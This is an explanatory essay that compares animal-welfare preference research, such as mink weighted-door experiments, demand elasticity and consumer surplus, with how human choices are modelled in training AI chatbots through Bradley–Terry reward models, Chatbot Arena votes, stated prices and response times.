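The seven combinations were an easy test, since random choices would pass it 87% of the time. The researchers therefore used their data to predict how worms would do on a harder set of eleven, which random choices would pass only 6% of the time. They put the worms' chance of passing at 98% or more, but this figure comes from a fitted curve rather than observed choices. Each worm also saw only one combination, so the worms were consistent on average, but any single worm may not be.

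More importantly, the study offered only two foods. It shows that worms' choices between them changed sensibly as each food became easier or harder to get, but it doesn't test what happens when a third is added. Katzen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a third option generally left worms' preferences unchanged, though with many exceptions. The worm result and the bird results can therefore both be right.

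### The same axiom in reward models

The Bradley–Terry model is Luce's axiom applied to two options. If an option's value is the exponential of its score, dividing the top and bottom of Luce's formula by v(A) gives the Bradley–Terry formula. The robot in the peanut example used the version for larger sets. Even when every choice is between two options, the axiom makes score gaps add up, so the odds of A against B and of B against C determine the odds of A against C.

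Chatbots are a hard case for the axiom because they can produce many versions of the same answer. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that guesses people's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" should each get half the votes. If "feline" is added as a third option, "dog" should keep its half, while "cat" and "feline" share the other. But a model with equal scores for all three predicts a third each, which would require some dog lovers to switch to cats. The constant ratio fails, even though each person's tastes are stable, because the votes come from two kinds of people, which a single set of scores can't represent.

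The mistake can make a reward model give a higher score to an answer that most people like less. Suppose 60% of people like detailed answers and 40% like short ones, and everyone sees two detailed answers and one short one. The people who like detailed answers split evenly between the two, so each gets 30% of the choices, while the short one gets 40%. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the short answer about 0.29 higher, which is ln(4/3), although most people would choose either detailed answer over it. The distortion gets worse as the chatbot improves, because a chatbot that mostly produces what the majority wants fills the list with similar answers that split the majority's choices.

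Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, who picked an informative answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs chose the preferred answer in about 70% of tests, but one trained on sets of one short and three informative answers chose it in less than half. The paper reports one prompt in detail, used no human raters, and relied on models that are now old, so it is best read as showing only that the failure can happen. Standard training uses pairs and so avoids the failure, which explains why it had attracted little notice.

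Some methods fail even when people compare only two answers at a time. One family of methods trains a chatbot to reproduce the mix of tastes in a population, treating the probability of each answer as its score. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the chatbot can express in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that it can express in 100 ways. Matching the pairwise votes makes each version of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each version of the less popular one. But the less popular idea has ten times as many versions, so the chatbot expresses the popular idea only about 13% of the time. Since longer messages allow more variations, Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour longer messages.

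### A test on Chatbot Arena

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the axiom's prediction for pairs using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The leaderboard ranks the models by their Bradley–Terry scores. The main data set held 1.8 million votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024.

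The test relies on an old idea that a difference in quality decides more votes when the options are otherwise similar. If two versions of a chatbot differ only in that one makes fewer mistakes, most people who notice will vote for that one. The better version may win less often against a chatbot with a completely different style, because taste also affects those votes. A single score per model can't capture both effects, so votes between near-copies should be more lopsided than their scores imply.

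Before using any votes, the researchers sorted pairs of models by how closely they were related. They then estimated a multiplier k for each kind of pair:

log-odds that model i beats model j = k × (score of i − score of j)

Unrelated pairs have k = 1 by definition, and plain Bradley–Terry assumes that every pair does. The results below leave out ties.

| Pair of models | k, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | k, 2025 votes |
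|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. In one comparison, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%. The 2025 data set is much smaller, so each of its figures is uncertain, but together they fit the votes significantly better than plain Bradley–Terry does.

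The size of the result depends on how ties are treated. People called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model, compared with 35% for unrelated pairs. When the analysis counted all ties, the multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.21, while the other two multipliers hardly changed. The votes also don't show why the effect occurs. People may judge similar answers by their few differences, or different groups of voters may care about features that related models share, as the dog and cat lovers did.

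Arena voters see only two answers at a time, so Bakshi and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test the effect of a third. They had four language models judge answers to 200 prompts, in pairs and in threes. When the third answer was a near-copy of one of the other two instead of an unrelated answer, the odds that the judges chose the uncopied answer over the copied one rose by about 10%, as the "feline" example predicts. But when the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average effect shrank to about 3%, with an interval that included zero. Part of the larger figure may therefore come from related models doing well on the same prompts. The evidence from people is even weaker. In a data set where 1,396 people rated two to four answers at once, the shift was clear for only one pair of models.

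### When it matters and what to do about it

The violation hardly matters for the leaderboard as a whole. About 89% of Arena votes are between unrelated models, and correcting for family ties barely changed the order. It matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one, because the scores give the wrong odds for that comparison. The lab can avoid this error by comparing the two versions directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other models stayed 2.5 points off regardless of the number of votes, so direct comparison should become the more accurate method at roughly 400 votes.

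It is less clear whether reward models have the same problem, and Bakshi and colleagues leave the question open. Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers from one chatbot to the same prompt, which are about as similar as two answers can be. But Arena scores a model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. In human comparisons of summaries, pairs from the same model gave a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect was not clear in the training portion of the data alone.

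The danger is greater when developers learn from choices among three or more answers, such as when a customer service agent picks one of several suggested replies. Xu and colleagues mention breaking each choice into pairs, so that the chosen answer counts as beating each of the others. In the example with two detailed answers and one short one, the short answer would still beat each detailed one by 40 votes to 30. A full ranking would correct this, because the 60% who like detail would put both detailed answers above the short one.

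Other models drop the axiom. The nested logit sorts similar options into groups and gives each group a number λ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the similarity makes no difference. Within a group, it multiplies score gaps by 1/λ, which is the k in the Arena test. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" have equal scores and the last two form a group, the share for "dog" is 1/(1 + 2^λ), which is a third when λ is 1 and approaches a half as λ approaches 0. Someone has to decide which options belong together, but that information seems to be useful. On Arena votes held back for testing, corrections based on shared family or similar wording improved predictions, mostly by predicting ties better. More flexible models, which had to learn from the votes alone which pairs to treat differently, gained almost nothing.

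The nested logit also has limits. For three of the four AI judges, it predicted choices among three answers worse than Luce's axiom did when λ was fitted to the judges' choices between pairs. Like any model in which each chooser takes the option they value most, it also obeys regularity, so it can describe a near-copy that takes choices away from the option it resembles, but not a decoy that increases choices of another option, as happened with the jays.

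## Measuring how much an animal wants something

A choice test ranks the options but doesn't show how strongly an animal prefers one to another. Repeating the test doesn't help, because even a weak preference can be consistent. Someone who always picks a clean cup over a chipped one may not be willing to cross the room for it. The clicks that developers use to train chatbots have the same limit, as do Bradley–Terry scores, because both reflect only how often one option beats another.

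Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, found that mice worked much harder to avoid bitter quinine than dilute acid, a difference that a ranking had not shown. Mice had ranked five drinks in the same order as the mice that Pfefferle and colleagues tested, with acid and quinine together at the bottom. In the new experiment, mice could poke a sensor once with their noses for an unpleasant drink, or work for plain water. Water took one poke on the first day and one more each day after that, and a mouse's test ended when it failed to earn water two days in a row. When the alternative was acid, the test was over after 24 days. When it was quinine, ten of the twelve mice were still making 64 pokes for a ten-second drink of water when the researchers stopped after 64 days. The order of the tests may explain some of the difference,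 since the quinine test came first, when the mice were youngest. The researchers repeated it at the end to check that older mice would still work, but they only went up to eight pokes.

### Food as a yardstick

Dawkins first tried to measure how strong hens' preferences were by making them give something up. In 1977, she made them choose between the outdoor run and food, and between the run and the company of other hens. Similarly, the hens that later squeezed into tiny cages to reach litter gave up space.

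Dawkins also gave hens a choice between litter and food after they had gone without food for 0, 3 or 12 hours. Food is a good standard for comparison because everyone accepts that animals need it, and because an experimenter can increase hunger by waiting. If a hen chooses litter after 3 hours but food after 12, her desire for litter lies somewhere between those two levels of hunger. The scale has only three points, and the tenth hour without food may matter much more than the second, but a farmer can understand it. Duncan and Kite used a similar comparison in 1987. They found that hens worked as hard for a nest box as for food after 20 hours without eating, according to *Operant animal welfare* (Patterson-Kane, Pittman and Pajor, 2008), a review of experiments in which animals work for resources.

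### Demand curves and elasticity

In 1983 Dawkins proposed a more systematic method, borrowed from economics. An experimenter makes an animal work for a resource, for example by pressing a lever ten times, and then changes the amount of work required. Plotting how much the animal takes at each amount of work gives a demand curve. In *Demand curves for animal consumers*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues found that these curves slope downwards, so animals take less as the work increases, just as human shoppers buy less when prices rise. Dawkins proposed that consumption should fall least for the things that matter most to the animal.

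Elasticity of demand measures how well it holds up. Newman and Ferrario (2020), in *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption*, give the formula as

E = (dQ/Q)/(dP/P)

where Q is the amount consumed, P is the price, and dQ and dP are small changes in each. Elasticity is therefore the percentage change in consumption for each one per cent rise in price. It is normally negative, but animal researchers usually drop the minus sign. It also equals the slope of the demand curve when both axes are logarithmic, which is how most experimenters calculate it.

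Suppose a mink visits a pool 40 times a day when it has to push a 100 g door, and the experimenter then doubles the weight to 200 g. If visits fall to 30, the elasticity is ln(30/40)/ln 2, or about 0.42 in size. If they fall to 10, it is ln(10/40)/ln 2, or 2 in size. (Dividing a 25% fall by a 100% rise would give 0.25 in the first case, but the formula is meant for small changes, and logarithms treat the doubling as a long series of them.)

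The two cases also differ in total effort. At the lower price, the mink pushes 40 × 100 g, or 4 kg a day. After the price doubles, it pushes 6 kg in the first case and only 2 kg in the second. Total effort rises with price while elasticity is below 1, peaks where it equals 1, and falls when it is above 1. Some researchers use an elasticity of 1 to separate necessities from luxuries. Newman and Ferrario cite human elasticities of about 3.8 for soft drinks and 0.4 for cigarettes, so a "necessity" in this sense is something buyers won't easily give up, whether or not it is good for them.

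Elasticity can also change along a single demand curve. Newman and Ferrario show data from a rat that worked for cocaine. Its consumption barely changed when the drug took little work to get and fell steeply when it took a lot, so its demand was inelastic in the first range and elastic in the second. Animal welfare researchers have usually assumed a constant elasticity and fitted one straight line, so the result can depend on how much work they required in their tests.

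Matthews and Ladewig (1994), in *Environmental requirements of pigs measured by behavioural demand functions*, used the method to compare food with company. In daily sessions, individual pigs had to respond 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 times to get food, contact with another pig, or just the opening of a door. Demand was least elastic for food and most elastic for the door, with company in between. The experiment offered a poor version of company, though pigs may well value food more anyway. Patterson-Kane and colleagues note that the pigs had only brief contact through a small opening, and suspect that experiments with such barriers underestimate how much animals want to be together. Such contact may have little to do with living in a group, whereas even a few seconds of access to food lets a pig eat.

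Income elasticity is another measure of how well an animal maintains its consumption. The experimenter keeps prices fixed and reduces what the animal has to spend, usually its time. The formula is the same except that income replaces price. If a cow has half as much time and cuts grooming by 80% but lying down by only 10%, lying down looks more important to her. But some activities are worth little in small amounts. When researchers cut the time that mink could spend with resources from 24 hours a day to two, use fell most for the resources the mink had used most, such as a second nest for sleeping. Asher, Kirkden and Bateson (2009), in *An empirical investigation of two assumptions of motivation testing in captive starlings*, point out that a tired animal with only a short time might not bother to sleep at all. An observer could then wrongly conclude that sleep is a luxury.

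### Houston's critique and the area under the curve

In *From an animal's point of view*, Dawkins (1990) argued that how much an animal will do or give up to reach or escape a situation indicates how it feels about it, and that withholding something with inelastic demand is likely to make the animal suffer. Houston (1997), in *Demand curves and welfare*, questioned this step. A seller can use elasticity to judge whether consumption will hold up as the price rises, but a farmer can't use it to judge how much an animal benefits from a resource. A measure based on what the animal does or gives up to get the resource may be better for that purpose.

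Suppose, for example, that an animal visits one compartment 40 times a day and another 10 times when both doors open freely. As the doors get heavier, visits to each fall in a straight line and reach zero at 2 kg. The animal makes four times as many visits to the first compartment at any weight below 2 kg. Yet the elasticities are identical at every weight, because each increase cuts visits to both by the same proportion. The reservation price, which is the heaviest door the animal will push to get in, is also the same for both.

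Consumer surplus does distinguish them. It is the area under the demand curve. Here that area is a triangle, so the surplus is ½ × 40 × 2 = 40 for the first compartment and ½ × 10 × 2 = 10 for the second. An animal that would have pushed 1.5 kg for a visit gains something when the door weighs nothing, and the area adds up these gains across all visits.

Dawkins replied to Houston later in 1997, but she had already objected in 1990 to using the area under the demand curve. It may exaggerate the value of things that animals do a lot when they take little effort, compared with things that take little time to do properly. In the example, the 40 visits might be glances at a neighbour and the 10 visits might be meals. Both criticisms seem right, because elasticity doesn't account for how much the animal consumes, and comparing consumer surplus requires units of consumption to be comparable across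 resources.

Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003), in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, concluded that consumer surplus should be more valid than price elasticity. One reason is that elasticity can reflect how quickly an animal has had enough of something rather than how much the animal values it. Suppose an animal licks a block of salt three times a day whether the door weighs 100 g or 200 g, but plays with a ball 40 times when the door weighs 100 g and 10 times when it weighs 200 g. Salt has an elasticity of zero and looks essential, while the ball has an elasticity of 2 and looks like a luxury. But the animal may want only three licks a day, and it does more work for the ball at both weights. Kirkden and colleagues also note that making a resource harder to reach reduces how much the animal can obtain overall, and that neither measure separates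 this effect from the animal's interest in the resource.

Reservation price avoids some of these difficulties because it needs only one entry at each price, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide how many minutes with a companion equal a mouthful of food. It suits resources that can't sensibly be divided into small pieces, such as a nest box, just as the price someone pays for a house is a better measure of its value to them than the number of houses they buy. But it doesn't show how often the animal wants the resource, and a strong animal can meet a higher price than a weak one.

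### The mink experiments

How hard an animal will work for something also depends on what it can get elsewhere. If a pig works for food for an hour and then returns to a pen with a full trough, it may refuse to work hard because it can eat later. Researchers call this an open economy. In a closed economy, the animal lives in the apparatus and can get the resource only by working for it.

In *The welfare of fur-farmed mink* (2001), Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough used a closed economy to test what mink miss on fur farms. Wild mink hunt on land and in water, while farmed mink live in wire cages with a nest box, water to drink and a paste-like food. Defenders of the farms argued that good health and successful breeding showed that mink had adapted to captivity. Brambell had disputed a similar argument about productive livestock.

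Eight male and eight female mink each lived in a farm cage connected to seven compartments. Six compartments each held one type of resource: a pool measuring 1.5 by 0.5 metres with 20 cm of water, a raised platform, objects such as traffic cones that changed daily, a second nest made of hay, toys such as tennis balls, or a plastic tunnel. The seventh was left empty to measure how hard the mink would work for extra space alone. The researchers weighted the entrance doors with between 0 and 1.25 kg, keeping each weight for seven days.

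The pool ranked first on every measure, with the most total effort, the highest reservation price, the largest consumer surplus and the least elastic demand. The evidence on reservation price was weak, though, because most of the mink could still open the heaviest door for several resources.

A second experiment with another sixteen mink therefore used doors of up to 3 kg. The researchers also moved the food into its own compartment, as a standard of comparison. On average, the heaviest door a mink would push was about 2,062 g for food, 2,000 g for the bath, 1,312 g for the tunnel and 1,281 g for toys. A bowl of water, new objects and a view of neighbouring mink fell in between, at about 1,600 to 1,700 g. These are heavy doors for animals that weigh between one and two kilograms. The difference between food and the bath was not statistically significant, but mink may still want food more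 than they want to swim. Many of them may have been close to the heaviest door they could push, which would hide the difference.

The researchers also looked for signs of stress by shutting fourteen mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measuring cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50% without food and by 34% without the pool, but did not rise without the hay nest or the empty compartment. The two increases did not differ significantly, although an experiment with so few animals could easily miss a real difference. Cortisol also helps the body release energy, so it can rise because an animal is moving more. The mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool also tended to become more active. Frustration could have caused both changes, or exertion could have caused some of the rise in cortisol.

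In *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough report that reservation price, consumer surplus and the two elasticities agreed well across four years of work on mink, and that they predicted the hormone response. A fault in the doors or compartments could affect all four economic measures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and the hormone response is a more independent check.

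### What the mink wanted from the water

The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Commission, reviewed this work in a 2025 opinion on fur farming. In *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues (2025) accept that mink value open water because they will work hard to reach it. They also describe studies that suggest mink may value other things as much. Hansen and Jensen had mink press a lever to get two minutes with either a running wheel or a small bath. The mink worked equally hard for both, and harder than for an empty box. When the water took more work to reach, they didn't use a freely available wheel any more than before, so the wheel apparently wasn't a substitute for water. The bath had about a third of the area of the pool in the earlier experiments, which may have reduced its value to the mink.

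Experiments that simply gave mink access to water baths produced mixed results. Two found no effect on stereotypic behaviour, such as repetitive pacing, which often indicates poor welfare. Two others found less of it, and in one, mink with baths spent 10% of their active time on such behaviour, compared with 29% for those without. Nielsen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from either outcome, because the baths differed in size and position and a cage with a bath may still be inadequate.

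Mink also vary greatly in how much they swim. Among eleven females watched for a day, the number of swims ranged from 0 to 177. In large enclosures, young females swam for an average of about two minutes a day and young males for less than one. An animal may value something it uses briefly, so these short swims are consistent with the effort mink make to reach water. But they suggest that swimming may not be the main attraction. Mink often walk along the water's edge, look in and dip their heads, and Nielsen and colleagues think that water mainly gives them something to explore.

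The opinion leaves open whether swimming is a need, but it lists the lack of open water among the reasons why current cages restrict movement and exploration. It concludes that farms cannot prevent or substantially reduce these problems within such cages. The weighted-door experiments had shown that mink wanted to reach the pool, but how much weight a mink will push can't show which part of the experience it wants.

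### Fewer but longer visits

The demand curves for mink had a more technical fault. As the doors got heavier, the mink made fewer visits but stayed longer, so the total time they spent with the bath, the hay nest and the new objects didn't fall. Video recordings also showed that they spent a larger share of each visit interacting with the resource. If an animal goes from 40 visits of three minutes to 20 visits of six minutes when the door's weight doubles, its elasticity is 1 if researchers count visits and zero if they count minutes. Neither figure measures changes in how intensely the animal uses that time.

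*A demanding task* (Sherwin and Nicol, 1998) argues that this rescheduling shows the animal is giving something up to keep its total time, and isn't merely a flaw in the method. An animal that visits half as often and stays twice as long has less freedom to fit its other activities around the visits. This is a fair point, but it requires researchers to examine the pattern of visits rather than reduce it to one slope.

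Matthews and Ladewig prevented long visits by limiting how long each reward lasted. This has a drawback, because some behaviour is satisfying only when the animal can finish it. Sherwin and Nicol suggest mating as a possible example. Patterson-Kane and colleagues describe calves that used a switch to keep a light on for 74% of the day, but earned far less light when each reward lasted only a limited time. Not all animals compensate for harder access with longer visits. Asher and colleagues found that starlings made shorter visits as the door became harder to open, perhaps because the heavier doors made them nervous.

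### The task and the sight of the reward

A test can underestimate how much an animal wants a reward if the task suits that reward badly. Dawkins and Beardsley trained hens to peck a key for food but could not train them to peck it for litter. Yet Matthews, Temple and Foster (1994), in *Quantifying the environmental requirements of layer hens by behavioural demand functions*, found that hens worked as readily for peat litter as for food. As with the key that enlarged the cage, the task may explain the failure, since hens may find it easier to learn that pecking brings food than that it brings a place to dust-bathe.

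The task an animal must do to reach a reward can change how attractive the reward is. Patterson-Kane and colleagues describe sows that usually preferred to give birth on soil. When they had to open a door to reach the soil, they gave birth equally often on soil and concrete, although they still worked for about as much access to the soil. The reviewers suggest that the door made the place seem less safe, because the door might not open again. They recommend using a narrow or steep passage instead, which takes effort to get through but never shuts the animal out.

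Results can also depend on whether the animal can sense the reward when it decides whether to work for it. Warburton and Mason (2003), in *Is out of sight out of mind?*, tested six mink with food, a bath, toys and unpredictable contact with other mink. In one version, the mink could sense the resources from where they made their choice. In the other, the resources were farther away and behind screens. Food ranked first in both versions, but the mink's motivation for toys, and possibly for company, fell when the cues were absent. The cues changed the number of visits at the lowest price, the elasticity and the consumer surplus for some resources but not others, and total effort showed a similar but non-significant trend. Only the fifth measure, maximum price, was unaffected. This is a point in its favour, but six animals are too few to rule out a small effect.

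Whether to include the cues depends on what the researcher wants to know. A mink on a farm without toys never sees one, so the version with screens comes closer to testing whether the mink misses them. A farmer deciding whether to buy toys needs to know how mink respond when the toys are in the cage. Patterson-Kane and colleagues add that an animal may be worse off without something it never seeks out, because it could suffer from a general lack of things to do.

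They also point out that there is no outside standard for how much work counts as a lot. How many times an animal presses a lever depends on the lever, so researchers need to compare the result with those for resources of known value, such as food at the high end and an empty cage at the low end. Results near either end are fairly easy to interpret, but there is no agreed way to interpret those in the middle.

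### When work is not a cost

Demand experiments assume that an animal has a limited budget and that effort uses it up. Asher and colleagues tested this with sixteen starlings that pushed through a door held shut by a magnet to reach either turf or leafy cover. The birds had higher reservation prices (the most force they would push against) and larger consumer surpluses when food was rationed, so their budget wasn't a simple stock of energy. If it had been, hungry birds should have pushed less. They may have pushed in the hope of finding food, because the researchers had rewarded them with mealworms during training, or hunger may have made them more active in general. The birds also responded differently to the same force depending on how much harder or easier it was than the day before.

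Some animals work for food even when the same food is available free. Researchers have observed this behavior, called contrafreeloading, in many species. One explanation is that working gives the animal information about where food is, which could be useful if the free supply runs out. Franks (2019), in *What do animals want?*, takes such studies as evidence that animals value effort and learning, which economic models treat as drawbacks. If an animal in a bare cage likes having a door to push, the weight of the door overstates what the animal has sacrificed. Comparing its effort with how hard it pushes the same door to enter an empty compartment helps correct for this.

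Franks identifies another problem that the empty compartment can't correct for. Every animal in a demand experiment learns how the apparatus works, chooses between resources, and controls when it gets them. Even an animal that refuses to work for a resource has made a choice. The experiment can therefore compare a pool with a toy, but it can't measure how much an animal benefits from having any choice at all, because every animal in it has some. For an animal that normally makes almost no decisions, having a choice could matter more than any of the resources.

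Franks suggests methods that demand less of the animal. In a conditioned place preference test, researchers give an animal an experience in a particular place, then measure how much time it spends there once the experience is no longer available. If it spends more time there than it did before, it probably valued the experience. For example, a researcher could let an animal control the lighting in one room, give it the same pattern of light without control in another, and see which room it goes back to.

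## Strength of preference in human feedback to AI

Developers who train chatbots on people's choices rarely ask anyone to work for the better answer, the way the mink worked to reach the pool. Their reward models' scores reflect only how consistently people choose one answer over another, even though the scores look like strengths of preference.

### Two mistakes with the same score

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to a chatbot's answer. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would choose the better version in both cases. If 99% of people do, the Bradley–Terry model gives each improvement the same score gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. Training on these scores rewards the chatbot as much for fixing the spelling as for fixing the medical advice.

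The gap can also understate how much people care. Suppose 60% of people want a chatbot to give a dying patient a blunt prognosis, 40% want it to be gentler, and both groups care deeply. The gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is less than a tenth of the gap for the spelling mistake.

Fraser and Matthews's warning about choice tests applies here too, since even a near-unanimous choice can reflect a slight preference. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a version of the Bradley–Terry model that shows where the information goes missing:

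P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)/q))

Here q is how noisy people's choices are on a given request. A gap of 1 with noise of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and so does a gap of 10 with noise of 10. We can therefore infer only the size of the gap relative to the noise from people's choices. The standard model sets q to 1 for every request, which assumes that people's choices are as noisy on requests about medicine as on requests about spelling.

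Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) point out in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that collecting more choices doesn't solve this, and that near-unanimous choices are particularly uninformative. If the share of people who prefer an answer rises from 99% to 99.9%, the gap rises from 4.6 to 6.9, but the expected number of dissenters among 100 raters only falls from 1 to 0.1.

In practice, developers seldom know the percentage either. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward model training with Chatbot Arena, where about 130 chatbots averaged more than 26,000 comparisons each. In a typical training set, each response appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to predict its score from responses with similar features. If raters reliably prefer correct spelling, the model can learn to score correctly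 spelled responses much higher than misspelled ones, even though no two people judged the same pair.

### What comparisons can't settle

Strength of preference matters when training improves some answers at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples while training a chatbot with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The chatbot fitted people's choices better overall after training, but it fitted 27% of the examples worse. Strength also matters under uncertainty. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system choosing between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. Knowing the order of the three outcomes isn't enough to decide whether to take the risk.

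Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the chatbot a developer likes best. In their proof, two chatbots differ on two requests. Chatbot A gives the better medical answer, and chatbot B writes the better-spelled letter. Two developers agree on which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about medicine and prefers A overall, while the other cares more about spelling and prefers B. The developers' comparison data are identical, so any such method must give both the same chatbot, even though one of them prefers the other chatbot.

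The word "always" limits the result, since a method may still succeed for most developers. There is also no conflict if one chatbot is better on every request. The proof assumes error-free comparisons, but real choices vary. The Bradley–Terry model is meant to infer strength of preference from that variation, but it runs into the same problem as the two 99% results.

### Asking people to name a price

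As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, for the most they would happily pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse one. The labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and a data set from the AI company Anthropic. They reported that this took 6–10% longer than simply choosing the better response.

One high value, 6.34, was for preferring a full answer to a question about data structures over a response that was just a spreadsheet error code. One low value, 0.13, was for the better of two accurate explanations of "nuclear family". Training then made the score gap between two responses match the stated price as closely as possible, after adjusting for how widely each labeler's prices varied.

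On pairs held back from training, this method predicted prices with 55.92% less squared error than DPO trained on comparisons alone. The prices therefore contain information that the comparisons don't. But the test favours this method, because it scores both methods on predicting prices and only this one learned from them. The test can't show that the prices measure how much the improvements matter.

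Another experiment came closer to testing that. Labelers compared and priced answers to three requests, then said which of two chatbots they preferred overall, when the chatbots differed only on those requests. Training on prices favoured the preferred chatbot in 90% of 401 cases, and training on comparisons did so in 83%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where prices were right 92% of the time and comparisons 33%. So comparisons were usually enough, and prices helped when they weren't. The result may somewhat overstate the advantage of prices, because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising.

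In a simulation, training on strength of preference also raised the average score by about 50% more than DPO did. But the simulation's labels were exact differences between a reward model's scores, and no labeler can be that precise.

The results of full training on the labelers' prices were mixed:

| Measure | DPO | Training on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
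| Same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the difference is mainly substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The table shows gains on substance and losses on style, as one would hope. But a language model decided which differences were substantive, the table has no margins of error, and the top row is close to chance for both methods. The advantage also depended on how far training could move the chatbot from its starting point. With a looser limit, the top row became 50% against 65%, and with a tighter one it was 34% for both. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

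### Prices that nobody paid

A labeler's stated price resembles the reservation price in animal research, except that the labeler never pays it, while a mink at a 2 kg door has to push it. Whitfill and Slocum cite economic research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. The adjustment for spread corrects for a labeler who doubles every price, but not for one who exaggerates only on some topics, such as by naming a high price for medical accuracy because it seems responsible.

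The labelers also had an incentive to say what others would say, because they earned bonuses for agreeing with one another on top of about $15 an hour. They agreed about 67% of the time on a separate set of shared examples. Only one labeler put a value on each pair in the training data, so nobody can check whether another would have valued it similarly.

The labelers also didn't have to give anything up. They could name a high price for every improvement, whereas a mink in a closed economy that spends effort on the pool has less left for the tunnel. Whitfill and Slocum suggest testing a fixed budget. They also tried setting the value of one reference improvement to 1 and asking labelers to value others relative to it, much as Dawkins used food as a yardstick for litter. The data set includes both kinds of judgment, so not all of its values are amounts of money.

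People also have different budgets, so five dollars means less to a rich labeler than to a poor one, just as a heavy door is less of an obstacle to a strong animal. Dividing by the spread of each person's prices corrects for this, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. Someone who finds most improvements trivial can end up with the same values as someone who finds them vital. Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of this problem by aiming to learn one developer's preferences instead of combining many people's.

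Money may also be a poor measure of some values, just as pecking a key may be a poor measure of how much hens want litter. A labeler might refuse to trade safe medical advice for better spelling, however large the improvement. Whitfill and Slocum prove that enough accurate prices would always identify the best chatbot, but their proof assumes that an acceptable trade-off exists. Also, the labeler who puts a price on a medical correction usually isn't the patient who would rely on it.

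Making people give something up for the answer they prefer would be a stricter test. Whitfill and Slocum say that ideally people would sometimes have to pay and would receive what they paid for, but that this is hard to arrange with a language model. A developer could instead offer users a better answer if they wait 10, 30 or 60 seconds, and record how many wait. This would resemble the weighted door and have similar difficulties. Some people are busier than others, and a user who hasn't noticed a medical error has no reason to wait for the correction.

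### Response time

Developers can record how long a choice takes without asking people to do anything extra. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough. A large difference in value produces a quick decision, and near-equal options produce a slow one. In the version that Sawarni and colleagues use, a value gap of r leads to these averages, with time in the model's own units:

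P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−2r)), average decision time = tanh(r)/r

When the gap doubles from 2 to 4, the share choosing A rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%, a difference that would take thousands of choices to measure well. But the average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.25. Decision times can therefore show differences in preference strength that are hard to detect from choices when almost everyone agrees.

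Response times can also help when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people value A above B by 1, and 40% value B above A by 3. B is ahead by 0.6 on average, yet the formula implies that people choose A 53% of the time. Those who prefer B decide more than twice as fast as those who prefer A. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that response times can make it possible to recover the average preference even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that choices with response times allow a reward model to adapt to new people, while choices alone do not.

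These results depend on the drift-diffusion model being right, and Echenique and colleagues also assume that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. They tested their method on 13,793 real choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. The method scored 0.998 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match in the relative weight given to money and delay. Using choices alone scored about 0.993 to 0.994, which left little room for improvement. Sawarni and colleagues found larger gains, but with simulated choices and response times.

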